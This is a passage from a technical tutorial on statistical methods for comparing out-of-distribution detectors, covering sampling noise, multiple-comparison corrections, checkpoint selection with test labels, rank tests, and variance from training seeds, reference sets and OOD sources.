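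To test whether 655 images are enough, they used 14 other OOD datasets with 2,000 to 50,000 images each. For each classifier and dataset, they picked the detector with the lowest FPR@95 on the full dataset and kept that choice fixed. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images and computed FPR@95 on each, always with the same ID images and threshold. The table shows five of the 14 datasets for one classifier, EVA02-L. The last column gives the average rank correlation between the order of all 21 detectors on a subset and on the full dataset, where 1 means identical orders.

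| OOD dataset | Images | FPR@95, all images | Mean of 1,000 subsets | Standard deviation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.21% | 1.21% | 0.43 | 0.970 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.89% | 16.90% | 1.36 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.00% | 18.06% | 1.23 | 0.974 |
| SSB hard | 49,000 | 33.13% | 33.18% | 1.82 | 0.978 |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.17% | 48.16% | 1.89 | 0.985 |

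In all 112 combinations of classifier and dataset, the mean FPR@95 over the subsets differed from the full dataset's value by at most 0.13 points, so a smaller dataset makes FPR@95 noisier but not systematically higher or lower. The paper averages this noise over the 14 datasets for each classifier. These averages range from 1.39 to 1.80 points, but the noise on a single dataset can fall outside that range.

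The standard deviations closely match the formula for a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, after a correction for drawing without replacement. The correction matters for ImageNet-O, where each subset contains a third of all the images. The formula alone gives 1.50 points instead of 1.23, and 1.50 is the better estimate of how much the result would vary between fresh samples of 655 images. Fi-ImageNet-1k has no larger collection to draw from, and the formula gives 1.86 points at an FPR@95 of 65%.

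All of these figures describe how the FPR@95 of one fixed detector varies with the choice of OOD images. They don't include error in the threshold, which is small with 48,365 ID images, and they don't measure the noise in AUROC or in the gap between two detectors.

The 655 images are more than enough to support the paper's main claim. With EVA02-L and the best detector for each dataset, FPR@95 is 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 48.2% on the hardest of the other datasets. The gap of 16.8 points is about nine times the standard deviation of 1.86.

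Differences between the leading detectors are much smaller. Rozumnyi and colleagues say in their appendix that the best two differ by at most 2.6 points, although their results for the classifier DINOv3-7B show a gap of 2.8 (64.4% and 67.2%). They consider the gap comparable to the sampling noise, so they report the strongest result without claiming a definitive ranking of the top detectors. The high rank correlations are consistent with that decision, because a correlation over 21 detectors can stay near 1 even if the top two swap places.

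Their caution is justified, but the noise of one detector cannot settle whether the 2.8-point gap is real. What matters is how often the two detectors disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* gives the minimum detectable difference for such paired verdicts, which depends on the share of inputs $d$ on which exactly one of the two is wrong:

$$2.8\times\sqrt{d/n}.$$

If the two detectors disagree on 10% of the 655 images, the smallest gap that a test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power is 3.5 points. If they disagree on 20%, it is 4.9 points. The observed gap of 2.8 points corresponds to 18 images. It would be significant by McNemar's test only if the detectors disagreed on fewer than about 75 images, and the published percentages are not enough to calculate that number.

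## Comparing many scores, layers and datasets

The paired test assumes that the researcher chose both scores before seeing any results. In many studies, researchers instead try many candidates and report the best one. For example, computing three distances on each of 24 layers gives 72 candidates. The best candidate's AUROC is too high on average, and an ordinary confidence interval or test does not correct for this.

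### The best of twenty useless scores

Suppose 20 scores carry no information about whether an input is OOD, and their AUROCs on 40 ID and 40 OOD inputs vary independently. Each AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.065. The largest of 20 independent standard normal values averages 1.87, so the best AUROC averages 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.065, or 0.62. There is a 64% probability that at least one of the 20 AUROCs differs significantly from chance at the 0.05 level.

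| Useless scores tried | Average best AUROC, 40 + 40 inputs | Average best AUROC, 500 + 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Real candidates are rarely independent, since adjacent layers of a model hold similar representations. If every two AUROC estimates have correlation $r$, the error in each estimate has a part that all scores share and a part of its own. The shared part averages zero and raises or lowers all the estimates equally, so the winner's expected advantage comes only from the separate parts and is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. The best of 20 useless scores then has an average AUROC of 0.59 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.54 at 0.9. But when the correlation is high, a lucky split raises all 20 AUROCs together, so 20 adjacent layers with an AUROC of 0.62 are not 20 independent confirmations.

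Choosing the best of several scores also inflates its estimated AUROC when the scores are useful. If ten scores all have a true AUROC of 0.75 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.6, the highest estimate averages 0.80 on 40 in-distribution and 40 out-of-distribution inputs. That score would appear to lead a single rival with a true AUROC of 0.74 by about 0.06, although the true lead is 0.01.

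Choosing a useless score's direction from the test labels also inflates its result, because it selects the larger of $A$ and $1-A$. A normal value lies 0.80 standard deviations from its mean on average, so with a standard deviation of 0.065, this selection raises the average from 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing both the best of 20 useless scores and its direction raises the average to 0.64.

### Checkpoints chosen with test labels

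Each checkpoint, a state of the network saved during training, is another candidate to compare. In *What Remains Without Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) measured how much detectors gain when test labels are used to choose the checkpoint. They studied UB-GOLD, a benchmark for finding anomalous graphs, such as molecules with unusual activity. The detectors train only on normal graphs, so their users have no labelled anomalies for choosing a checkpoint. UB-GOLD's code nevertheless keeps the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, a rule the benchmark's paper does not mention. Lu and Yan also checked 14 other code bases, and eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or other settings.

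They re-ran the benchmark's 12 detectors on nine datasets, with five folds each, and compared four selection rules. The last column shows Oracle's average lead over each of the other rules, in AUROC points.

| Rule | Checkpoint | Other settings | Oracle's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Highest test AUROC | Tuned on test labels | |
| Last | Final one | Tuned on test labels | 5.12 (3.97 to 6.24) |
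| Val-Normal | Lowest average anomaly score on held-out normal graphs | Tuned on test labels | 4.13 (3.32 to 4.79) |
| HP-Free | Same as Val-Normal, in a separate run | Defaults in the code | 5.66 (4.27 to 6.86) |

Oracle, Last and Val-Normal take checkpoints from the same training run, so the gaps between them come only from the choice of checkpoint. Each of the 12 detectors gained at least 2 points on average from the test labels. Lu and Yan obtained the intervals by resampling the nine datasets rather than the folds, because folds of one dataset share training graphs.

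Part of the gain is real, because anomaly labels can identify a better checkpoint. To separate this part from luck, Lu and Yan chose checkpoints on one half of the test graphs and measured AUROC on the other half, using eight of the datasets. These checkpoints beat the final ones by 2.86 points. Choosing and reporting on the same half added another 3.64 points, slightly more than half of the total gain. They also shuffled the labels, so that no checkpoint was truly better than another, and picking the best one still gained 3.80 points over the last. This check searched the whole training run, whereas the benchmark's rule can stop early, so 3.80 is an upper limit for that rule.

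The checkpoint rule also changed the ranking. CVTGAD led SIGNET by 76.1 to 74.7 under Oracle but trailed it by 71.1 to 71.6 under Val-Normal. These two detectors stayed ahead of the other ten under every checkpoint rule, but the order of the rest was less stable. The rank correlation between the Oracle and Val-Normal orders was 0.76, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.85. Default settings changed the order even more. OCGTL, for example, fell from 68.8 to 60.1.

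*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) found a more drastic reversal in a related task, detecting anomalous nodes within a single graph. It compared three detectors on seven graphs, with ten training seeds each. On a graph of photography products, the detector DEMO came first with an AUROC of 0.888 when the study picked the best epoch (one pass through training) on the test set, but last with 0.774 when it picked the epoch on validation data. Across the seven graphs, another detector, NSReg, led on three under the test-set rule and on five under the validation rule.

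For Hossain and colleagues' own detector, choosing the epoch on the test set raised measured performance by 0.045 to 0.080 on three small graphs whose "anomalies" were relabelled rare classes, but by only 0.002 to 0.014 on three graphs with real fraud labels. Luck may not explain all of this difference, because the validation data for the relabelled graphs contained only one of the anomaly classes in the test data, so the epoch that did best on validation could still detect the others poorly. The fraud graphs had only one anomaly class.

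### Bonferroni, Holm and the bootstrap of the maximum

Researchers who have to reuse the same evaluation labels for many comparisons can correct their tests for the number of comparisons. The usual aim is to keep the probability of any false positive across all the tests below 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, and the probability of any false positive is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, no matter how the scores are correlated. With 40 in-distribution and 40 out-of-distribution inputs, a score then needs an AUROC of about 0.70 to be significantly better than chance, compared with 0.63 for a single test. Comparing all pairs of scores requires a much stricter threshold, because 20 scores form 190 pairs and each p-value has to be below 0.00026.

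Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose five scores are each compared with kNN distance, and the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni's limit is 0.01 for all five, so only the smallest is significant. Holm's limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant and the procedure stops at 0.030.

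Both corrections are too strict when scores are highly correlated, because 20 nearly identical scores offer far fewer than 20 chances of a false positive. The bootstrap of the maximum learns the correlation from the data. To compare 20 candidates with a baseline:

1. Draw a stratified resample of the inputs, carrying all scores along with each input.
2. Compute each candidate's lead over the baseline, subtract the lead observed on the original data, and divide by that lead's standard error.
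3. Record the largest of these 20 values, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

A lead is significant if it exceeds that percentile times its own standard error. Subtracting the observed lead in step 2 is essential because the resamples then show how large the biggest lead would get if no candidate were truly different. For 20 independent leads, the percentile is about 3.02, the same as Bonferroni. If every pair of leads has a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 2.5. On a split with only a few inputs per class, this method has the same weaknesses as the ordinary bootstrap.

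### Selecting on development data and testing once

Instead of correcting for multiple comparisons, a researcher can choose the best candidate on development data and run one ordinary test on the evaluation split. This uses up labelled inputs, so the two approaches need a fair comparison. Suppose a researcher has 80 ID and 80 OOD inputs and wants to know whether any of 20 candidates beats kNN distance. With the standard errors from the running example, a significant result requires the following leads over kNN distance.

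| Procedure | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni on all 80 + 80 inputs | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap of the maximum on all 80 + 80 inputs, correlation 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Choose on 40 + 40 inputs, test the winner on the other 40 + 40 | 0.09 |

Splitting the data and correcting for multiple comparisons require similar leads, but splitting has two advantages. First, the winner's lead on fresh inputs is an unbiased estimate, whereas a corrected test on all the data controls false positives but leaves the winner's lead inflated. Second, a correction requires a complete count of everything the researcher tried, including abandoned layers, values of $k$ and score directions, while a single test on untouched data does not.

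The disadvantage is that a candidate chosen using 40 and 40 development inputs may be mediocre. With only a few candidates, a correction usually makes better use of scarce inputs. Holding back an evaluation split makes more sense when the search is large or informal, and is the obvious choice when development data are available from elsewhere.

The written protocol for the evaluation split should then name this one contrast. Hossain and colleagues committed 40 predictions to version control, each with the result that would falsify it, before running the relevant experiments. They reported both the 17 predictions that were confirmed and the 12 that were falsified.

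### Friedman's test and its follow-ups

With several datasets, averaging AUROCs lets one dataset with unusually large gaps dominate the result. The Friedman test uses only ranks. Rank the $K$ scores from best to worst within each of $N$ datasets (or other blocks, such as training runs), and let $\bar R_j$ be the average rank of score $j$. If all scores were equally good, their average ranks would be close to $(K+1)/2$. The statistic

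$$Q=\frac{12N}{K(K+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{K+1}{2}\right)^2$$

measures how far they spread, and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom when no score is better than another. Ranks discard the size of a gap, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.10.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give a worked example with six scores for separating a CIFAR-10 classifier's correct predictions from its errors. The example uses 15 blocks, which are five training runs of each of three training methods.

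| Score | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 |
| Largest class probability (MSR) | 3.07 |
| CTM | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

$Q$ is 46.2, with a p-value below $10^{-8}$, so the scores are not all equally good. The Friedman test doesn't identify which ones differ, so a follow-up test has to compare pairs. Conover's test divides the gap between two average ranks by a standard error,

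$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}^2-N\sum_j\bar R_j^2\right)}{N(N-1)(K-1)}},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the rank of score $j$ in block $i$. In the example this is 0.44, and a gap has to exceed 0.874 to be significant without a correction. GEN and learned confidence differ by 0.53, so the test cannot tell them apart. Learned confidence and MSR differ by 0.867, just below the limit, but GEN and MSR differ by 1.40, which is significant. "Indistinguishable" therefore does not carry over from one pair to the next. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier look for groups in which no two scores differ significantly, and such groups can overlap. They report GEN with learned confidence as the top group.

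The paper's appendix prints a different formula, $\sqrt{K(K+1)/(6N)}$, which would require a gap of 1.34 and group Energy with fDBD. But the paper lists Energy on its own, and all five groups in its example match the formula for Conover's test given above, so the error seems to be in the printed formula rather than in the analysis.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the usual choice for comparing two scores on several datasets. It ranks the differences in performance by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones, and compares the sum with the sums from every possible pattern of signs. Five datasets allow 32 patterns, and two of them have all signs equal, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore cannot reach the 0.05 level with five datasets, even if one score wins on all of them. The smallest possible p-value is 0.031 with six datasets and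 0.002 with ten. With a Bonferroni correction for three pairs of scores, the test needs at least seven datasets to reach significance.

These p-values also assume that the datasets are independent, but related datasets are not. For example, SuperCIFAR-100 consists of the CIFAR-100 images with their 100 classes merged into 20, and LSUN-cropped and LSUN-resize are two versions of one collection of scenes. A score that happens to suit the images in one version will probably suit them in the other. In the extreme case, where versions of the same collection always give the same result, five datasets that include three such versions provide only three independent results. The chance that all five favor the same score by luck alone is then 25% instead of 6.25%.

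### Twenty-two scores under near, mid and far shifts

The full study by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applies rank tests to a large comparison. It covers VGG-13, a convolutional image network trained from scratch with three training methods, and a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They took most of these networks from an earlier project and trained only the TinyImageNet ones themselves. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SuperCIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each ID source, they grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by clustering four distances in the representations of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text.

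They tested 22 scores, half based on a classifier's outputs and half on its last internal representation. The scores included Mahalanobis distance and its length-normalised version, Mahalanobis++, but not plain kNN distance. They tuned the scores on ID validation data only, which avoids the optimistic bias that Lu and Yan measured.

One of their two measures, AUGRC, averages the share of inputs that are both OOD and accepted over all possible shares of accepted inputs. If a share $\pi$ of the test inputs is OOD, then

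$$\text{AUGRC}=\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})+\tfrac12\pi^2,$$

so on a fixed set of inputs it orders scores exactly as AUROC does. The other measure, AURC, divides by the number of accepted inputs and can give a different order.

The scores that appeared most often in the top groups depended on both the network and the distance of the OOD data.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong predictions on ID data | GEN, MSR, learned confidence | GEN, MSR |
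| Near-OOD | Energy, largest raw output (MLS), NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, Energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM measures the angle between a representation and the classifier's weights for the closest class, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the similarity to the nearest reference examples. Kernel PCA error is similar to the residual score but nonlinear. pNML measures how easily the last layer could be refitted to give the input any label.

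Mahalanobis++ beat the plain version in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but rarely reached a top group. In a further test on 47 ImageNet models, however, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other. Results on small images may therefore be a poor guide to which score works best on larger ones, and vice versa.

The top groups are less sharply defined than they look. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, they rest on p-values that are not corrected for the 231 pairs of scores compared. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also report results with Holm's correction for the 48 combinations of training setting, ID source and OOD distance. With the correction, the average top group grows from 2.8 to 5.0 scores, and only 14 groups stay the same. No score drops out, because a stricter test can only make more pairs indistinguishable. The correction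 therefore supports the scores already in a top group but weakens the case that the others are worse. For example, CTM is in 10 of the 12 near-OOD top groups on VGG-13 after correction, up from 6.

Even in the corrected groups, related blocks are treated as independent. For near-OOD detection with CIFAR-10 as the ID source, two OOD datasets, five training runs and two measures make 20 blocks. AURC and AUGRC evaluate the same scores on the same images, so they do not provide separate evidence. The other blocks mostly repeat the comparison with another training run, which does little to show whether the ranking would hold on a third OOD dataset. The pairing is also a problem for VGG-13, because the researchers chose separately for each score whether to use networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Two scores in one block can therefore come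 from different networks, and the gap between them then partly reflects that choice.

The overall pattern is more credible than any single group. The shift on VGG-13 from output-based scores towards geometric ones appears with all three training methods. With Holm's correction, fDBD is still in 9 of the 12 far-OOD groups, and kernel PCA error still leads in three of the four mid-OOD settings on the ViT. When the researchers replaced their measures with FPR@95, the score with the best AUGRC rank stayed in the top group in 83% of the 48 combinations.

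Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would do well on a new network from the geometry of its ID representations. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, where it produced a shortlist of about eight scores per model. The shortlists had a 55% to 80% smaller gap in AUGRC to the best score than always using CTM, the strongest single score. But random shortlists of the same length achieved more than half of that improvement, probably because a list of eight has eight chances to include a good score. The predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones on the ImageNet models and the fine-tuned ViTs.

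## Accounting for training seeds, reference sets and OOD sources

The intervals so far assume a fixed trained model, reference set and OOD source. Changing any of the three could change which score performs best.

### Variance that new test inputs do not reveal

If the sources of variation act independently, their variances add up. For a score averaged over $M$ trained models, $R$ reference sets and $K$ OOD sources,

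$$\text{SE}^2=\text{SE}_{\text{inputs}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{source}}^2}{K}.$$

$\text{SE}_{\text{inputs}}$ is the standard error from the earlier sections. The three $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of AUROC across training seeds (the random starting states of training runs), across reference sets of the same size, and across OOD sources. A bootstrap of the test inputs estimates only $\text{SE}_{\text{inputs}}$.

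Suppose the test-input error is 0.05, as for Mahalanobis distance in the running example, and AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds. Leaving out the last two terms gives the following standard errors.

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 40 + 40 inputs | $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.03^2}$ | 0.058 |
| Ten models, the same 40 + 40 inputs | $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.03^2/10}$ | 0.051 |
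| One model, 400 + 400 inputs | $\sqrt{0.05^2/10+0.03^2}$ | 0.034 |
| Ten models, 400 + 400 inputs | $\sqrt{(0.05^2+0.03^2)/10}$ | 0.018 |

Training nine more models barely helps on the small split, because an unusual draw of inputs affects all ten. The calculation assumes that all models misrank the same inputs. If the misranked inputs partly differ between models, averaging over models also removes some of the input error. With 400 inputs per class, the seeds cause most of the error, and adding inputs cannot bring the standard error for one model below 0.03.

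In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) split the variance of AUROC in the same way and simulated the effect of ignoring the seeds. They compared two training methods with equal true AUROCs on 2,000 ID and 2,000 OOD images. With a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, 95% intervals from resampling only the images contained the true difference in 53% of simulations. Training more models did not improve this coverage, because the intervals narrowed as the estimate became more precise.

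Comparing two scores on the same models again requires the standard deviation of their difference. If the lead of 0.06 in the running example also has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, its standard error rises from 0.047 to 0.056 and the interval widens from [−0.03, 0.15] to [−0.05, 0.17].

### Ten seeds and a range of 50 points

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) gave an early demonstration of how much seeds can matter. They trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy stayed close to 92.7%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. They then computed seven OOD scores on each network. The table shows four, with AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100.

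| Score | House numbers as OOD: mean (SD) | Range | CIFAR-100 as OOD: mean (SD) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 76.8 (14.9) | 50.0 | 64.3 (7.7) | 24.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.3 (6.3) | 23.0 | 63.9 (6.8) | 21.5 |
| Energy | 84.3 (1.5) | 4.8 | 87.8 (0.4) | 1.3 |
| Largest class probability | 85.8 (1.1) | 3.3 | 85.9 (0.4) | 1.3 |

With house numbers as OOD, kNN distance ranked first of the seven scores for some seeds and last for others. This variation is unlikely to come from one failed training run, although such a run could produce a range of 50 points on its own. In the supplement, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, kNN distance detected 19% of the house numbers on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points and a range of 47. With that range, one outlier among ten otherwise similar runs would give a standard deviation of at most about 15 points, so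 several runs must have differed widely.

In Szyc and colleagues' other image task, with CIFAR-100 as OOD, the three scores based on the classifier's outputs took the same top three places for all ten seeds. Their conclusion that someone could obtain almost any ranking by choosing the seed is therefore too strong for this task.

Redrawing the OOD images mattered far less. The researchers took 100 random samples of 10,000 images from collections of 50,000 or more, and the AUROCs had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.3 points. According to the supplement, only two scores swapped places in AUROC, and their averages were nearly identical (75.56 and 75.52). But the AUROCs were this stable because the samples were large. If the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 2 to 5 points for 40 OOD images. On a split like the running example, the draw of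 OOD inputs can therefore matter as much as the seed does for many scores.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining changes the representation a lot but the decisions between classes very little. Distance scores must describe each class in about 2,000 dimensions using 5,000 images, so they would be sensitive to such changes. This explanation fits the table above but not their experiment with text. They trained the language model BERT with eight seeds to sort news articles into three topics and used a fourth topic as OOD. The largest class probability was the least stable score, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, and Mahalanobis distance was the most stable, with 2.6. Neither type of score appears to be reliably more stable.

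Later studies have found smaller seed effects. For a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports average AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.945 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. Averaging over several OOD sets, as these figures do, can hide larger variation on a single set. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) separates the seed of the classifier from the seed of a detector trained on top of it. Average AUROC ranged only from 94.02 to 94.17 across detector seeds, while the standard deviation across classifiers was 0.4 to 0.6 points.

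Even a standard deviation below one point can affect published rankings. In eight benchmark comparisons that Szyc and colleagues list, the best detector led the second-best by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. The lead for each seed is therefore worth reporting alongside the two detectors' averages.

Changing the training recipe tends to have a larger effect. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet-trained networks with the same architecture but different training recipes. The category of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the interaction between network and detector explained 21%. The interaction matters more when comparing detectors because it means that a detector's advantage depends on the network, whereas a difficult OOD category can lower every detector's AUROC without changing their order.

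Several detectors did best or nearly best on the network with the standard recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these detectors were developed on such networks and rely on their particular patterns of activity. With only one network per recipe, the study cannot separate the effect of a recipe from that of its seed. But the differences between networks can be large. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the energy score's AUROC ranged from 52.5 to 90.4 across networks on ImageNet.

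### The same input with another reference set

A new reference set changes the means, covariances or stored neighbours, and therefore every score, even when the network stays the same. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect for single inputs in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*. They kept an input fixed, resampled the reference examples with replacement within each class, keeping class sizes the same, and recomputed the input's score. They repeated this 200 times and called the standard deviation of the scores verdict instability.

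Their main analysis uses the Euclidean distance to the closest class mean, plus a penalty that is zero for most inputs. Without the penalty, a formula predicts the instability. Let $c$ be the closest class, $n_c$ its number of reference examples, $\Sigma_c$ its covariance, and $u$ the direction from its mean to the input, as a vector of length 1. Then

$$T(x)\approx\sqrt{\frac{u^\top\Sigma_c\,u}{n_c}}.$$

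The numerator is the variance of the class along $u$, the direction from the class mean to the input. Drawing new examples shifts the class mean by a random step with covariance $\Sigma_c/n_c$. A small shift changes the distance to the input mainly through its component along $u$, so the numerator includes only the variance in that direction.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the reference data had standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. With 100 reference examples, the distance of an input at (3, 0) has an instability of 2/10, or 0.2. An input at (0, 3) is equally far from the mean, but its instability is only 0.05.

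Instability can be converted into the probability that a new reference set would reverse the verdict. If the score varies roughly like a Gaussian and the threshold is $\lambda$, this flip probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|S(x)-\lambda|}{T(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a threshold of 2.8, both inputs are flagged with a margin of 0.2. For (3, 0) this is one standard deviation, so the verdict would flip in 16% of cases. For (0, 3) it is four standard deviations, and the verdict would almost never flip.

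Lee and Kang's full formula, including the penalty, explained 82% to 97% of the variation in instability on four image collections, without any fitted parameters. Three of these collections had the same number of reference examples in each class, so they provided no evidence on whether the class count matters. The fourth, DermaMNIST, contains photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, with 80 to 4,693 reference images per class. When Lee and Kang replaced each class count with the average count, the explained variation fell from 92% to 28%. With only the three largest classes, whose counts differed by a factor of about six, it fell from 97% to 76%. A rare lesion may differ from a common one in more than its number of images, but the individual counts also improved the prediction when Lee and Kang assigned unequal counts at random to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

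If two classes have equal variance, one with 80 examples has 7.7 times the instability of one with 4,693. A small reference set can therefore be adequate for its common classes but still make OOD detection unreliable near its rare ones.

Lee and Kang compared 11 common OOD scores with verdict instability on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Nine tended to be lower where instability was higher, although people often read a high score as a sign that the detector is uncertain. Far-OOD inputs usually lie in directions along which the reference class varies little, so their distances are large but stable. If a system sent a person the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis distance, the verdicts on the remaining inputs would be less stable on average than if it had sent random inputs. Averaged over sending different shares of the inputs, up to half, the difference was 3% to 4% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and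 13% on DermaMNIST.

This result may not extend to other scores, because Lee and Kang measured instability for their simple distance and compared the other scores with it without resampling each one. Mahalanobis distance also depends on an estimated covariance. For Gaussian data with far more examples than dimensions, error in the mean contributes about $1/\sqrt n$ to the instability of a distance $D$, and error in the covariance contributes about $D/\sqrt{2n}$. With 200 examples, the covariance part is 0.1 at a distance of 2 and 0.5 at a distance of 10. The largest Mahalanobis distances would then be the least stable, the opposite of what Lee and Kang found for their own score. The verdicts on those inputs could still be stable, because such inputs are usually far from the threshold. Calculating the flip probability for the score in use would show which verdicts might change. A stable verdict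 can also be wrong, since instability measures only whether another reference set would give the same verdict.

Measuring how the reference set affects a comparison requires repeating it with other reference sets. With 1,000 spare ID examples, a researcher can form five separate sets of 200, compute Mahalanobis and kNN distance from each, and calculate one score's lead over the other for each set on the same evaluation split. The standard deviation of the five leads estimates $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ for the lead.

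If there are only 200 reference examples in total, a bootstrap is an alternative, but it can distort both scores. A resample of 200 contains about 126 different examples on average, so in 150 dimensions its covariance typically has no inverse, even when the original covariance does. For kNN distance with $k=1$, the nearest example is missing from 37% of resamples, which makes the distances too large. A fixed amount of shrinkage and a slightly larger $k$ reduce these problems, but the results are still only approximate.

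### How many datasets a ranking needs

Training more models or drawing more reference examples does not show how a score would perform on another kind of OOD input. Knopov and Shvai point out that resampling one benchmark cannot reveal the effect of having chosen it, and that measuring this effect requires several benchmarks or an explicit model of how they differ. In the Fi-ImageNet-1k study, the choice of OOD dataset changed FPR@95 far more than the sampling of images within a dataset did.

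Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, measured the effect of several such choices in the related field of anomaly detection. They ran seven fast methods, including kNN distance and the local outlier factor, on 690 datasets. They varied one factor at a time: the random seed, the performance measure, the methods' settings or the selection of datasets. For each factor, they made 100 random choices. They ranked the methods under each choice, then averaged the standard deviations of the seven methods' ranks.

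Seeds had a negligible effect and the measure had a small one, while the settings and the number of datasets mattered most. The overall rank instability was about 0.34, which is not small given that the average ranks of the seven methods differed by only 1.51, from 3.37 for the best to 4.88 for the worst. Five of the seven methods came first in more than 10% of the benchmark configurations. For any of these five, trying at most eight random configurations was enough to find one in which it won. This did not work for the weakest methods, one of which never came first.

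Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, which reduces the instability to about 0.2. When computing time is limited, they advise adding more datasets rather than more seeds.

This advice need not contradict the 50-point range in Szyc and colleagues' experiment, because "seed" means something different in the two studies. Szyc and colleagues retrained a deep network with each seed, which changed the representation that every score used. Klüttermann and colleagues applied mostly classical methods directly to fixed data, and some of these, such as kNN distance, involve no randomness once the data and settings are fixed. They also typically ranked methods over 100 datasets at a time, so chance differences on individual datasets largely averaged out, whereas Szyc and colleagues reported each task separately.

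For distances computed on a fixed, publicly released network, extra seeds are therefore pointless unless some other step is random, and adding OOD sources is more useful. A claim about a training method or networks in general also requires networks trained with different seeds.

Most comparisons of OOD scores can't use two hundred datasets, but even a few sources are enough to check whether a lead depends on one of them. Suppose the lead of Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of 0.05 between OOD sources. With three sources, the standard error from this variation alone is 0.05/√3, or 0.029. Because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. This makes the interval ±0.12, even with unlimited inputs from each source. Listing the three leads separately is more informative than reporting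 their average.

### Resampling by trained model

The units to resample are the ones that would be new if someone repeated the study to check the claim.

| Claim about | What to resample |
|---|---|
| Further inputs for this model and reference set | Test inputs |
| Other models trained in the same way | Trained models and test inputs |
| Other reference sets of this size | Reference sets and test inputs |
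| Other kinds of OOD input | OOD sources and the inputs within them |

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a bootstrap that resamples training seeds and test examples together. To compare two scores computed on the same trained models:

1. Draw as many models as there are in the study, at random and with replacement.
2. Draw one stratified resample of the test inputs, and use it for all the drawn models and both scores.
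3. Compute the lead of one score over the other for each drawn model, and average these leads.
4. Repeat and read off the interval as in the paired bootstrap.

If each of the two methods has its own models, as in a comparison of training methods, the models have to be drawn separately for each method.

This bootstrap is unreliable with very few models. Knopov and Shvai found that its 95% intervals contained the true difference in only 84% of simulations with two models per method and a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds. With five to eight models, coverage was 94% to 95%. When results varied little between seeds, the intervals were too wide and contained the true difference in at least 98% of simulations, because the bootstrap counts some of the input noise more than once.

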